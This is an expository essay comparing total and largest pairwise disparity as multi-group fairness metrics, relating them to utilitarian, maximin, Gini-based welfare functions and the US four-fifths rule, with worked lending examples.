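# Total Disparity or Largest Disparity: Utilitarian and Rawlsian Readings of Fairness Metrics

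## Group rates, gaps and welfare functions

A fairness metric is a number that describes how differently a decision system treats different groups of people. Banks use such systems to screen loan applications, employers use them to sort CVs, and some American courts use them to estimate who will reoffend. Researchers have proposed dozens of fairness metrics, most of them for comparing two groups, such as men and women. With more than two groups there are several differences, and to get a single score, one has to choose how to combine them. Duong and Conrad (2024), in *Towards Fairness and Privacy*, linked that choice to an older debate in ethics and economics. They likened the sum of the differences to utilitarianism and the largest difference to the American philosopher John Rawls's theory of justice. Their comparison connects the statistics of discrimination with the part of economics that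 ranks distributions of welfare, two fields that developed separately.

### Rates and gaps

The groups come from a protected attribute, a personal characteristic on which the law restricts unequal treatment. *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* (Žliobaitė, 2015) lists the main ones in European Union directives as race and ethnic origin, disability, age, religion or belief, sexual orientation, gender and nationality. People who design metrics usually take the list as given, but the mathematics works for any attribute that sorts people into k groups, where k is at least two. In one of their datasets, on bank customers, Duong and Conrad use type of job as the protected attribute, which gives twelve groups. Two attributes can also be combined into one, so three ethnic groups and two sexes give six groups.

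Žliobaitė notes that discrimination also requires one outcome to be better than another, as getting a loan is better than not getting one. A group's favourable-outcome rate, or "rate" for short, is the share of its members who receive the better outcome. If 100 members of a group apply for a loan and 30 get one, the group's rate is 0.30. In symbols, the rate of group i is rᵢ = P(y = 1 | z = i), the probability of the favourable outcome y = 1 for someone whose protected attribute z has the value i.

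Statistical parity holds when all the rates are equal:

r₁ = r₂ = … = rₖ

The condition is also called "demographic parity" or "independence", the second because it requires the outcome to be statistically independent of group membership. It applies both to the decisions of a finished system and to the historical records engineers use to build one. Duong and Conrad apply it to the records, looking for a subset of a dataset, or a mixture of real and artificial data, in which the groups' rates are closer together.

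Exact equality becomes less likely as the number of groups grows, so in practice the useful quantity is the distance from it. For two groups this is the gap, the absolute difference between their rates:

gap between i and j = |rᵢ − rⱼ|

Rates of 0.30 and 0.50 give a gap of 0.20, as do rates of 0.70 and 0.90. Because the gap is an absolute value, it is also the same whichever group has the higher rate.

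Equal rates are a demanding standard, and some differences between groups may have a justification. Žliobaitė's definition of a fair model allows for this: predictions may differ across groups only as far as characteristics other than the protected ones justify. Other metrics build in an allowance of this kind by comparing a different rate. One option is the true positive rate, which for a lender is the share of a group's creditworthy applicants who get the loan. Another is an error rate, such as the share of people the system wrongly labels as high-risk among those who would never have reoffended. *Equalized odds*, a criterion from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), requires both the true positive rate and the false positive rate to be the same in every group. (The false positive rate is the share of true negatives that the system marks as positive, a definition that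 the textbook chapter *Classification* sets out along with its relatives.)

The dispute that brought the field to wide notice was about error rates. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, mislabelled black defendants as future criminals almost twice as often as white ones. Yet defendants with the same score were about equally likely to reoffend whatever their race, so COMPAS roughly met a different standard of equal treatment. Whichever rate is used, the gap between two groups is an absolute difference, and the problem of combining many gaps is the same. The main caution is that a high error rate is bad for a group, whereas a high favourable-outcome rate is good for it.

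### Scoring a distribution of welfare

Economists use a social welfare function to combine measures of how well off each person or group is into a single score, with higher scores better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* attributes the standard form, W(U₁(x), …, Uₙ(x)), to the economists Abram Bergson and Paul Samuelson. Here x is a state of society, Uᵢ(x) is the utility of person i, or how well that person fares, in that state, and W is the rule that combines the utilities.

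Chen and Hooker (2021), in *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization*, apply the idea to automated decisions. Their example is a bank that chooses how much to lend to each applicant. Every set of loans produces a list of utilities, and the bank looks for the set within its budget that has the highest W. The utility of a loan need not equal its size, since the same sum may do more for a poorer applicant.

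Economists typically care only about how W ranks the alternatives, so they treat two formulas that rank all distributions the same way as the same welfare function. Doubling every score does not change the ranking, and neither does dividing a sum by the number of groups, as long as that number is fixed.

The utilitarian function is the average (or, equivalently, the sum) of welfare. For k groups with welfare levels u₁ to uₖ:

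W = (1/k)(u₁ + u₂ + … + uₖ)

With equal weights, a gain of a given size counts the same whoever receives it. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, point out that even choosing equal weights is a judgment about how value should be distributed. Using groups as the units involves a further choice, because the formula gives a group of fifty people the same weight as a group of five thousand. The average over groups can therefore differ from the average over people.

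The maximin function looks only at the bottom of the list:

W = min(u₁, u₂, …, uₖ)

Maximin is short for "maximise the minimum". It is often called Rawlsian, after Rawls's difference principle, under which inequality is acceptable only as far as it improves the position of the worst-off. Rawls framed the principle in terms of primary goods, such as income and opportunities, rather than utilities.

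Maximin compares distributions only by their worst-off members. A refinement called leximin breaks ties by comparing the next worst-off, and so on up the list. The Stanford entry illustrates the difference with the distributions (1, 2, 5), (1, 3, 5) and (1, 3, 6). Maximin ranks all three equally because the lowest number is always 1. Leximin ranks the second above the first because its middle number is higher, and the third above the second because its top number is higher.

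Economists test welfare functions against general principles. One of the two that matter most for comparing distributions is the Pareto principle, which says that a change is an improvement if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Going from (1, 2, 5) to (1, 3, 5) is such a change. The utilitarian function and leximin both rank the second distribution higher, but maximin ranks the two equally. Maximin therefore satisfies only a weaker version of the principle, which applies when everyone gains.

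Under the transfer principle, also known as the Pigou–Dalton principle, moving a unit of welfare from someone better off to someone worse off, without reversing their order, does not make a distribution worse. Under a stricter version, the move makes it better. Moving one unit from the top to the bottom of (1, 3, 5) gives (2, 3, 4). The utilitarian score stays at 3, since the total is still 9, while the maximin score rises from 1 to 2. If the unit goes to the middle person instead, the result is (1, 4, 4), and neither score changes. Leximin ranks the new distribution higher in both cases. All three functions satisfy the weak version, but only leximin satisfies the strict one.

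### Four lending policies

Suppose a lender's applicants fall into four groups of equal size and the lender can choose among four policies. The table gives each group's rate under each policy, along with two welfare scores that provisionally treat a group's rate as its welfare.

| Policy | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Utilitarian score | Maximin score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
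| B | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.675 | 0.40 |

Because the groups are the same size, the utilitarian score is the share of all applicants who get a loan. With 100 applicants in each group, A and B each lead to 200 loans, C to 80 and D to 270.

Both functions rank D first and C last. The Pareto principle alone determines these two positions, because every group has its highest rate under D and its lowest under C.

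A and B are harder to rank. Their utilitarian scores are equal. Maximin and leximin both rank B higher, because its lowest rate is 0.02 above A's. The Pareto principle does not rank them, since going from A to B helps groups 1 and 3 and hurts groups 2 and 4. The transfer principle does not rank them either, because the change combines two transfers with opposite effects. Moving 0.02 from group 4 to group 1 narrows a gap, while moving 0.18 from group 2 to group 3 opens one between groups that were both at 0.50.

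Utilitarianism and maximin are also the two ends of a family of functions that Chen and Hooker describe, called *alpha fairness*, in which a parameter α sets how much weight goes to the worse-off. When α is 1, the score is the sum of the logarithms of the uᵢ. For any other α, it is the sum of uᵢ^(1−α), divided by 1 − α. Setting α to zero gives the utilitarian sum, and letting α grow without limit gives maximin.

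A and B tie at α = 0, but once α rises above zero the family ranks A higher, where two of the groups have middling rates. At α = 1, the ranking follows the product of the four rates, which is about 0.053 for A and 0.047 for B. B overtakes A only at some α between 11 and 12, where the small advantage of its lowest rate outweighs everything else. Someone with a moderate dislike of inequality would therefore pick A, while someone concerned almost exclusively with the lowest rate would pick B.

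### Can a measure of gaps be a measure of welfare?

A discrimination measure can start from the same four rates as a welfare function, but it scores the differences between groups, and lower scores are better. The utilitarian and maximin functions instead score how well off the groups are. Policy C satisfies statistical parity exactly, so it has no gaps, but it has the lowest welfare score on both functions.

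The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* uses a related distinction that Joel Feinberg drew in 1974 between comparative justice, where what a person is due depends on how others fare, and non-comparative justice, where it does not. A gap is comparative by definition, while a group's own rate describes only that group. A welfare function can still combine that rate with other groups' rates in a way that is sensitive to inequality.

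A gap between group rates is easy to write as a welfare function. Chen and Hooker do this for two groups by giving each person a utility of 1 if selected and 0 otherwise, and defining W as one minus the gap between the groups' average utilities. W is highest when the selection rates are equal. They also object that such measures ignore efficiency, the total benefit that the decisions produce. Rosenfeld and Xu likewise argue that fairness constraints can make benefits equal but cannot express how much benefit there is overall. Duong and Conrad hold that discrimination measures can be seen as social welfare functions, and they apply the utilitarian and Rawlsian labels on that basis.

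*Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization* (2024) works in the opposite direction, starting from alpha fairness and examining whether the selection policy that maximises it produces some form of parity between groups. That analysis concerns the best policy, whereas Duong and Conrad's labels raise the question of whether ranking policies from smallest to largest disparity gives the same order as a utilitarian or maximin welfare function, and if it does so only for some sets of policies, which sets those are.

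## From many gaps to one number

To rank policies by disparity, an analyst decides which groups to compare and how to combine the resulting gaps into a single score. Either decision can change the ranking.

### Choosing the comparisons

Žliobaitė describes three ways to extend a two-group measure to k groups, borrowing from machine-learning methods that sort items into more than two classes:

- compare every pair of groups, which gives k(k−1)/2 gaps;
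- compare each group with everyone outside it, which gives k gaps;
- compare each group with a single reference group, which gives k−1 gaps.

The four groups in the lending example give 6, 4 or 3 gaps, and the twelve job types in the bank dataset give 66, 12 or 11.

Comparing a group with everyone else can hide differences. Under policy A, group 2 has a rate of 0.50, and the other three groups combined also have a rate of 0.50, so group 2's gap is zero. Yet its rate is 0.20 lower than group 4's and 0.20 higher than group 1's.

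Using a reference group avoids this problem, but someone has to choose the group. Žliobaitė calls it the "regular group", as opposed to the protected groups, and also notes in the survey that with several protected groups, analysts typically compare each one with the most favoured group. The regular group and the most favoured group can differ, since the majority group does not always have the highest rate, and the most favoured group can change from one policy to the next.

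Duong and Conrad compare every pair of groups to treat them equally without presuming which is unprivileged. The number of gaps therefore grows roughly with the square of the number of groups.

### Sum, average and maximum

Žliobaitė had described the options in words, and Duong and Conrad wrote them as formulas. In the notation used so far, their three measures are:

total gap = Σ |rᵢ − rⱼ|, summed over all pairs i < j

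average gap = total gap × 2/(k(k−1))

largest gap = max |rᵢ − rⱼ|, taken over all pairs

Duong and Conrad call the total the "sum of absolute statistical disparities" and the largest gap the "maximal absolute statistical disparity". The average is the total divided by the number of pairs, so the total and the average rank policies identically when the number of groups is fixed. They can rank datasets with different numbers of groups differently, because a dataset with 66 pairs can have a much larger total than one with 10 pairs even if its average gap is smaller. The total can also exceed 1, although Duong and Conrad initially define a discrimination measure as a number between 0 and 1.

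The four policies score as follows.

| Policy | Rates | Total gap | Average gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30, 0.50, 0.50, 0.70 | 1.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.32, 0.32, 0.68, 0.68 | 1.44 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| C | 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.40, 0.60, 0.80, 0.90 | 1.70 | 0.28 | 0.50 |

A lower number is better, so both rules rank C first and D last, whereas the utilitarian and maximin functions rank D first and C last. The two rules rank A and B differently. Policy A has one gap of 0.40, four of 0.20 and one of zero. Policy B has four gaps of 0.36 and two of zero. A therefore ranks higher by sum (1.20 against 1.44), and B ranks higher by maximum (0.36 against 0.40).

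This disagreement depends on comparing every pair. The next table shows the sum and the maximum for the other two sets of comparisons, with the group with the highest rate as the reference.

| Comparisons | Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each group with the rest | Sum | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0 | 0.93 |
| Each group with the rest | Maximum | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.37 |
| Each group with the highest | Sum | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0 | 0.90 |
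| Each group with the highest | Maximum | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.50 |

When the highest group is the reference, even the sum ranks B ahead of A, because B has two groups at the top and this comparison counts each lower group's shortfall once, while the pairwise sum counts it twice. When each group is compared with the rest, the sum still ranks A ahead of B, but D moves slightly ahead of B. A description of a measure as "adding up the gaps" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which gaps. Duong and Conrad's utilitarian label applies specifically to the sum over all pairs.

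Žliobaitė recommends reporting the maximum of all the comparisons as the final score, and bases this advice on personal conversations with legal experts. The one alternative the survey offers is to add up the scores, weighted by group size. It does not give a formula, and pairwise comparisons can be weighted in more than one way because each pair involves two group sizes. One natural choice is to multiply each gap by both groups' shares of the population.

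With equal-sized groups, these weights don't change the ranking. But suppose groups 1 and 4 each make up 45% of applicants, and groups 2 and 3 each make up 5%. The weighted total is then 0.099 for A and 0.090 for B, so B now has the lower total as well as the smaller maximum gap. If groups 2 and 3 each make up 45% instead, and groups 1 and 4 each make up 5%, the weighted total is 0.019 for A and 0.090 for B, so A's total is much lower. The largest gap between A's groups is 0.40 in both cases, because the maximum doesn't depend on group size.

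Duong and Conrad repeat the advice to use the maximum, adding that the choice depends on the ethical context. They then interpret both options in terms of welfare, calling minimising the sum "analogous to the utilitarian viewpoint", which aims to maximise the general utility of the population. They write that minimising the largest gap corresponds to Rawlsian welfare if one decides to "care for the least well-off group".

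They cite a work for each tradition, but they do not define a group's utility or derive either label from the formulas. They give the average no label, even though it ranks policies the same way as the sum when the number of groups is fixed. Both of their reasons concern how well off people are, which a gap does not measure. The passage is best read as a suggestion about how to choose a measure, and the labels need a separate argument.

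### How far the two rules can disagree

The sum and the maximum are more closely related than the dispute over A and B suggests. The largest gap limits the total gap to a certain range, and with two or three groups it determines the total exactly.

To see why, put the rates in ascending order, x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ … ≤ xₖ, and let dₘ be the step from xₘ up to xₘ₊₁. The largest gap, L, is the distance from the bottom to the top, so it equals the sum of all the steps:

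L = d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ₋₁

The gap between any two groups is the sum of the steps that lie between them. Step dₘ has m groups below it and k − m groups above it, so it is part of the gap for m(k − m) pairs. Adding up over all pairs gives the total gap, T:

T = Σ m(k − m)dₘ, summed over m = 1, …, k−1

T and L are thus built from the same steps, but T gives more weight to steps near the middle of the ranking. The weight m(k − m) is smallest for the first and last steps, where it equals k − 1. It is largest in the middle, where it equals k²/4, rounded down if k is odd, which mathematicians write as ⌊k²/4⌋. Putting the smallest weight on every step gives a lower bound for T, and putting the largest weight on every step gives an upper bound:

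(k − 1)L ≤ T ≤ ⌊k²/4⌋L

With two groups, both bounds equal L, so the total gap equals the largest gap. With three groups, both bounds equal 2L, so the total is always twice the largest gap. The middle group's position doesn't affect the total for a given largest gap, because moving it closer to one end takes it further from the other by the same amount. In both cases, the two rules rank all policies identically.

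Total disparity T and largest disparity L can rank policies differently only when there are at least four groups. With four groups, T can be anywhere from 3L to 4L. Policy A is at the lower bound, 3 × 0.40 = 1.20, because its two middle groups have the same rate. Policy B is at the upper bound, 4 × 0.36 = 1.44, because its groups split evenly between two rates. Policy D falls in between, with a total of 1.70 in a range from 1.50 to 2.00.

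The bounds also imply that the maximum and the sum can rank two policies differently only if the smaller of the policies' largest gaps is more than (k − 1)/⌊k²/4⌋ times the other. With four groups this fraction is 75%, and B's largest gap is 90% of A's. If B's largest gap had been below 0.30, B would also have had the smaller sum, whatever the other rates were.

The largest gap and the total can disagree more when there are more groups. The fraction falls to 67% with five groups, 56% with six and 31% with twelve. For example, with twelve groups, one policy might give six of them a rate of 0.50 and the other six a rate of 0.63. The largest gap is then 0.13 and the total is 36 × 0.13 = 4.68. Another policy might give one group a rate of 0.30, one a rate of 0.70 and the remaining ten a rate of 0.50. Its largest gap is 0.40, about three times as large, but its total is 11 × 0.40 = 4.40, so the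 second policy is better by the total.

All three datasets in Duong and Conrad's experiments have enough groups for the choice to matter. The Adult dataset, which records people's incomes, has five racial groups, the COMPAS dataset has six, and the bank dataset has its twelve job types. The two rules don't conflict in a comparison of men and women, or of three age bands, as long as every pair has equal weight. Weighting the sum by group size changes the step weights, and the rules can then disagree with as few as three groups.

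### Several protected attributes

So far, each person has belonged to one group. Real datasets often record several protected attributes, such as age, sex and nationality, which adds another choice about how to combine gaps. *Measuring and Mitigating Bias for Tabular Datasets with Multiple Protected Attributes* (Duong and Conrad, 2024) distinguishes two approaches.

The intersectional approach merges the attributes into one. Each combination, such as young women or old men, becomes a subgroup, and everything above applies unchanged. But the number of subgroups rises quickly. Three attributes with two values each give eight subgroups and 28 pairs. Some combinations may not occur in the data, and Duong and Conrad leave these out because they have no rate to compare. Other subgroups may have very few members, which makes their measured rates unreliable.

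The alternative is to measure each attribute separately and then combine the results. This takes two aggregation rules:

score = agg₂ { agg₁ |rᵢ − rⱼ| }

The inner rule, agg₁, combines the gaps between groups within one attribute, such as gaps between ethnic groups. The outer rule, agg₂, combines the scores of the different attributes. Each rule can be a sum or a maximum, and a measure can use a sum inside and a maximum outside, so a label such as "utilitarian" or "Rawlsian" that fits one level may not describe the whole measure.

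Suppose a lender's approval rates for men and women differ by 0.30, and its four ethnic groups have the rates of policy A. If we sum the gaps within each attribute and then across attributes, sex contributes 0.30 and ethnicity 1.20, mainly because four groups form six pairs and two groups form only one. If we average within each attribute instead, ethnicity contributes only 0.20, less than sex. If we take the maximum at both levels, the score is 0.40 and comes entirely from ethnicity. The disadvantage of a plain sum is that an attribute can count for more simply because the dataset divides it into more categories.

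Duong and Conrad use a dataset of four people to show how far the intersectional and separate approaches can diverge. An old man and a young woman receive the favourable outcome, while an old woman and a young man do not. Half of each age group and half of each sex therefore receive it. Measured separately, age and sex each have a gap of zero, so the overall score is 0. But each of the four subgroups has a rate of either 0 or 1, so the largest intersectional gap, for instance between old men and young men, is 1, the highest possible value.

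Researchers call this problem "fairness gerrymandering". A system looks fair on every attribute taken separately but treats people with some combination of them badly. No outer rule can fix this, because the gaps it combines were measured one attribute at a time. If those gaps are all zero, their sum and their maximum are zero too, however badly the system treats people with a particular combination.

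Legal scholars make a similar distinction. In *Multi-dimensional discrimination in Law and Machine Learning*, Roy, Horstmann and Ntoutsi (2023) distinguish cumulative discrimination, in which each ground causes an identifiable disadvantage and the disadvantages add up, from intersectional discrimination, in which the grounds cannot be separated. Their cumulative example is a minimum height for security jobs, which excludes more women than men and more people of some nationalities than others, so it disadvantages women of those nationalities most. Their intersectional example is a ban on headscarves for teachers, which specifically affects religious Muslim women.

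The separate approach matches cumulative discrimination, which Roy and colleagues write in much the same way, as a sum or a maximum over the attributes. They also describe sequential discrimination, which someone faces at several stages, for example over gender when applying for a job and over age at the final interview. Neither of Duong and Conrad's approaches captures this, because both measure a single outcome.

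Discrimination on several grounds is common, but the law handles it unevenly. In a 2015 Eurobarometer survey that Roy and colleagues cite, about a quarter of the discrimination cases people reported involved more than one ground. The European Court of Justice has resisted treating intersectional discrimination as a separate category, while Spain passed a law in 2022 that explicitly covers it.

Duong and Conrad suggest the separate approach to measurement when there are many subgroups or when intersectional discrimination is not considered important. The first condition is statistical, since comparing many small subgroups tends to exaggerate the disparity. The second is a moral judgment, and the four-person example shows how much can depend on it.

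### The maximum in recent research

The maximum remains a common choice for more than two groups. It is easy to compute because, as Duong and Conrad point out, the largest gap always equals the highest rate minus the lowest. A program can find it by going through the list of rates, without calculating every pairwise gap.

Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, use it to define what an outside auditor should estimate when testing a model through queries. For each ordered pair of groups, they subtract the second group's average outcome from the first's, and they take the largest difference as the model's fairness violation. They keep the sign of each difference so that the audit can identify which group is favoured. Keeping the sign doesn't change the final number, because every pair appears in both orders and the largest difference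 is still the highest average minus the lowest.

*When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (Alsayed, 2026) applies the same rule to a face recognition system, subtracting the lowest group value from the highest for false positives, false negatives and accuracy. The experiment is weak evidence about real discrimination because its four groups come from the first letter of people's names, but it is a useful example of how researchers report several groups at once. The paper also lists the accuracy of the worst-served group as a separate measure. In its representative results, group accuracies range from 0.83 to 0.90, so the accuracy gap is 0.07 and the worst-group accuracy is 0.83. If every group's accuracy fell to 0.83, the gap would be zero and the worst-group accuracy would stay the same.

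### The four-fifths rule

Under the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978, an employer compares each racial, ethnic or sex group's selection rate with that of the group with the highest rate. If a group's rate is less than four-fifths of the highest, agencies generally treat this as evidence of adverse impact. In Žliobaitė's terms, the group with the highest rate is the reference group.

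The rule resembles the maximum because a single group below the threshold is enough to raise concern. Small shortfalls for several groups do not add up to a violation, as they could under a sum. The worst comparison and the largest gap also always involve the same two groups, the lowest and the highest.

The rule, however, uses a ratio instead of a gap. Rates of 0.01 and 0.02 differ by only 0.01, but they fail because the lower is half the higher. Rates of 0.80 and 0.95 differ by 0.15 and pass, with a ratio of 0.84.

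Applied to the lending example purely as arithmetic, the rule flags three groups under A, two under B, none under C and two under D. The lowest ratios are 0.43 for A, 0.47 for B, 1 for C and 0.44 for D, so ranking by the lowest ratio gives C, B, D, A. As with the largest gap, B ranks ahead of A. But D also ranks ahead of A here, because D's rates are higher overall and the same absolute gap is proportionally smaller.

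Žliobaitė writes that US courts deem decisions discriminatory when the ratio is below 80%, but a ratio that low does not settle a case. The rule is used to detect disparate impact, in which a seemingly neutral practice disadvantages a particular group. National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) explains that once a plaintiff shows that a selection procedure has such an impact, the employer can defend it by proving that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Measures based only on group rates do not account for this defense.

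The rule's official status is now in doubt. On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which gives legal advice to the US executive branch, concluded that the Uniform Guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers employment. The Justice Department said the guidelines had pressured employers into racial discrimination by making them liable for unequal outcomes regardless of their likely intent.

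The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, planned to rescind its interpretive guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review, and as of early December the rescission did not appear to be final. Other agencies have also retreated. ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reported that the department rescinded its own disparate-impact standard in July.

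The underlying statute has not changed. According to the National Law Review, private plaintiffs and state agencies can still bring disparate-impact claims under Title VII. Burrows, a former chair of the commission, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that these provisions also protect workers from unfair barriers that employers create by using AI.

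## Which welfare function each measure implies

Economists have a standard method for turning a welfare function into an inequality index, and it often works in reverse. One can use it to test Duong and Conrad's labels by working out which inequality measures the utilitarian and maximin functions imply, or by looking for welfare functions that rank policies the same way as the total gap or the largest gap.

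### From welfare to inequality and back

According to *Social Welfare Function-based Measures*, the British economist Hugh Dalton presented an inequality measure based on social welfare in 1920. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Serge-Christophe Kolm with introducing the modern method in 1969, and Anthony Atkinson and Amartya Sen with popularising it over the next few years. The method was meant to measure how much inequality harms welfare, whereas older indices only described how spread out incomes were.

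The method takes an unequal distribution and finds the equal distribution with the same welfare score. The level that everyone has in that equal distribution is the "equally distributed equivalent", e. If the welfare function is averse to inequality, e is below the mean, and the index is the shortfall as a share of the mean:

index = 1 − e/mean

Rearranging gives e = mean × (1 − index). Since e ranks distributions exactly as the original welfare function does, the mean and the index together determine that ranking.

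For policy A and alpha fairness with α = 1, e is the geometric mean of the four rates:

e = (0.30 × 0.50 × 0.50 × 0.70)^(1/4) ≈ 0.479, so the index is 1 − 0.479/0.50 ≈ 0.043

With 100 applicants in each group, this function gives A's 200 loans the same score as about 191 loans spread evenly. A higher α would give a lower e and a higher index. Atkinson (1970) found that rankings of countries by income inequality depended heavily on the choice of α, and concluded that measuring inequality requires stating a welfare function.

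For the utilitarian function, e always equals the mean, so the index is zero for every distribution. The method therefore can't derive the total gap, or any other measure of inequality, from utilitarianism. For maximin, e is the lowest rate. In absolute terms, the loss from inequality is the mean minus the lowest rate, which is 0.20 for A, 0.18 for B, 0 for C and 0.275 for D. This gap runs from the worst-off group to the mean, whereas the largest gap runs from the worst-off group to the best-off.

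A utilitarian can still object to unequal incomes. If each extra pound adds less to a person's utility than the one before, moving money from rich to poor raises total utility. According to the Stanford entry, an index derived on this assumption reflects the shape of people's utility functions, not a principled aversion to inequality. Similarly, a utilitarian could rank A above B if a group benefited less from each further rise in its rate. The lending example leaves this out by treating the rate itself as welfare, which makes sense if every loan is worth the same to whoever receives it.

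### The total gap is a Gini measure

The total gap matches a well-known welfare function, though not the utilitarian one. The Gini coefficient, the most familiar measure of income inequality, links the gap to this function. The World Bank handbook *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* calculates the coefficient as the average difference between two randomly chosen incomes, divided by twice the mean income.

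To calculate it for k groups, make a k × k table with the difference between every two rates, including each group with itself. Every pair of groups appears twice, so the entries add up to twice the total gap, T. Dividing by the k² cells gives an average difference of 2T/k², and dividing that by twice the mean gives the Gini coefficient, G:

G = T/(k² × mean), or equivalently T = k² × mean × G

Sen proposed measuring social welfare as the mean multiplied by one minus the Gini coefficient. Substituting for G gives

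W = mean × (1 − G) = mean − T/k²

Sen's function is thus the average rate minus a fixed fraction of the total gap. With four groups, the fraction is one-sixteenth.

| Policy | Mean rate | Total gap | Gini coefficient | Sen's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 1.20 | 0.150 | 0.425 |
| B | 0.50 | 1.44 | 0.180 | 0.410 |
| C | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.200 |
| D | 0.675 | 1.70 | 0.157 | 0.569 |

The Gini coefficient and the total gap can produce different rankings. D has the largest total gap, but its Gini coefficient is lower than B's because the coefficient measures differences relative to the mean, and D's mean is higher.

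Sen's function can also be written as a weighted average of the rates. Stark and Budzinski (2021), in *A social-psychological reconstruction of Amartya Sen’s measures of inequality and social welfare*, calculate how much welfare rises when one person's income does. In the notation used here, the weight on the group in position m, counting from the lowest rate, is (2(k − m) + 1)/k². For four groups the weights are 7/16, 5/16, 3/16 and 1/16, with the worst-off first. Policy A's score is

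(7 × 0.30 + 5 × 0.50 + 3 × 0.50 + 1 × 0.70)/16 = 0.425

The World Bank handbook calls this quantity the "Sen mean". Sen's welfare is the average of the lower of two rates when two groups are drawn at random, allowing the same group twice. This explains the weights, because the worst-off group has the lower rate in seven of the 16 possible draws, the next group in five, the next in three, and the best-off group only in the one where it is drawn both times. The welfare function behind the supposedly utilitarian measure is therefore an average of maximin comparisons between pairs of groups.

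Among policies with the same mean rate, the one with the smallest total gap always has the highest Sen welfare. A and B have the same mean rate, and A has both the smaller total gap and the higher Sen welfare. Policies with the same mean also have equal utilitarian scores, so a utilitarian would be indifferent between A and B.

The mean stays the same if a lender has a fixed number of loans to give and the groups are of equal size. Similarly, recommender systems have a limited amount of user attention, or exposure, to share among the items they rank. *Optimizing generalized Gini indices for fairness in rankings* (2022) treats minimising the Gini index of item exposures as equivalent to maximising the corresponding welfare function. For utilities in general, where the total can change, it warns that minimising the Gini index may lead to a result that is not Pareto-optimal, meaning that some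 alternative would help someone and hurt nobody. Duong and Conrad's procedure can change the mean, since it involves removing records from a dataset or adding artificial ones.

The formulas so far count every group equally. If groups differ in size and the mean is the average over people, the penalty that keeps the link with the Gini coefficient is the sum of the gaps, each multiplied by both groups' shares of the population. This is the weighted total from the earlier example, where groups 1 and 4 each made up 45% of applicants. Its values were 0.099 for A and 0.090 for B, and both policies still have a mean of 0.50, so Sen's welfare is 0.401 for A and 0.410 for B.

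Sen interpreted the pairwise differences psychologically. In any pair, the person with less could be "suffering from some depression on finding his income to be lower", and the Gini coefficient adds up these feelings, much as one could add up what the philosopher Larry Temkin calls complaints. Stark and Budzinski develop the idea into a measure of social stress, so that Sen's welfare becomes total income minus total stress, divided by the number of people. On this reading, the total gap is partly utilitarian because it is a sum of harms, but the only harm it counts is being behind others. It leaves out the mean, which includes what people gain from the loans themselves.

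### When the largest gap matches maximin

Duong and Conrad call the largest gap Rawlsian, as does *Towards Harmless Rawlsian Fairness Regardless of Demographic Prior* (2024), which measures a classifier's fairness by the largest difference in accuracy between any two groups. "Rawlsian" fits the largest gap better than "utilitarian" fits the sum, because the largest gap, L, is the highest rate minus the lowest, and the lowest rate is the number maximin uses.

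If the highest rate is the same under every policy, L can shrink only if the lowest rate rises, so the two criteria rank all policies identically. This might happen at a bank that approved 90% of applications from its best-served group under every policy and could change only the other groups' approval rates.

With two groups of equal size, a fixed mean is also enough, because the two rates are then equally far from the mean and the lower rate is the mean minus half the gap. Stark (2024), in *A Note on Sen’s Representation of the Gini Coefficient*, reaches a related result by adjusting the coefficient. Under the usual formula, when one person has all the income, the Gini coefficient is (n − 1)/n, or 0.5 for two people. Multiplying it by n/(n − 1) makes the maximum 1. With this correction, Sen's welfare function for two people equals the lower income, so it coincides with maximin. Fairness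 research still most often compares two groups, and in these comparisons the total gap, the largest gap and maximin all give the same ranking at a fixed mean.

The match fails when there are more groups. A fifth policy, E, has rates of 0.30, 0.55, 0.55 and 0.60, with the same mean as B, 0.50. E's largest gap is 0.30 and B's is 0.36, so E ranks higher by the largest gap. But the worst-off group has a rate of 0.30 under E and 0.32 under B, so B ranks higher by maximin. E has a smaller gap only because its best-off group has a rate of 0.60 instead of 0.68.

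It is possible to say how far the two criteria can diverge. The distance from the lowest rate to the mean is the average of all the groups' distances above the lowest rate. The lowest group contributes zero, the highest contributes L, and each of the others contributes something between zero and L. For k groups, this gives

L/k ≤ mean − lowest rate ≤ (k − 1)L/k

With two groups, the lowest rate is L/2 below the mean, where L is the largest gap. With four groups, it is between L/4 and 3L/4 below the mean, so a policy with a mean of 0.50 and a largest gap of 0.40 could have a lowest rate anywhere from 0.20 to 0.40. If two policies have the same mean, the one with the smaller largest gap is certain to have the higher lowest rate only if its largest gap is less than 1/(k − 1) times the other's, where k is the number of groups. This fraction is one-half for three groups, one-third for four, and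 one-eleventh for the twelve job types in the bank dataset.

### Why the rankings reverse

A, B and E have the same mean. Including C and D also changes the mean, and both labels then fail in a more basic way.

| Criterion | Ranking of the four policies, best first |
|---|---|
| Total gap | C, A, B, D |
| Largest gap | C, B, A, D |
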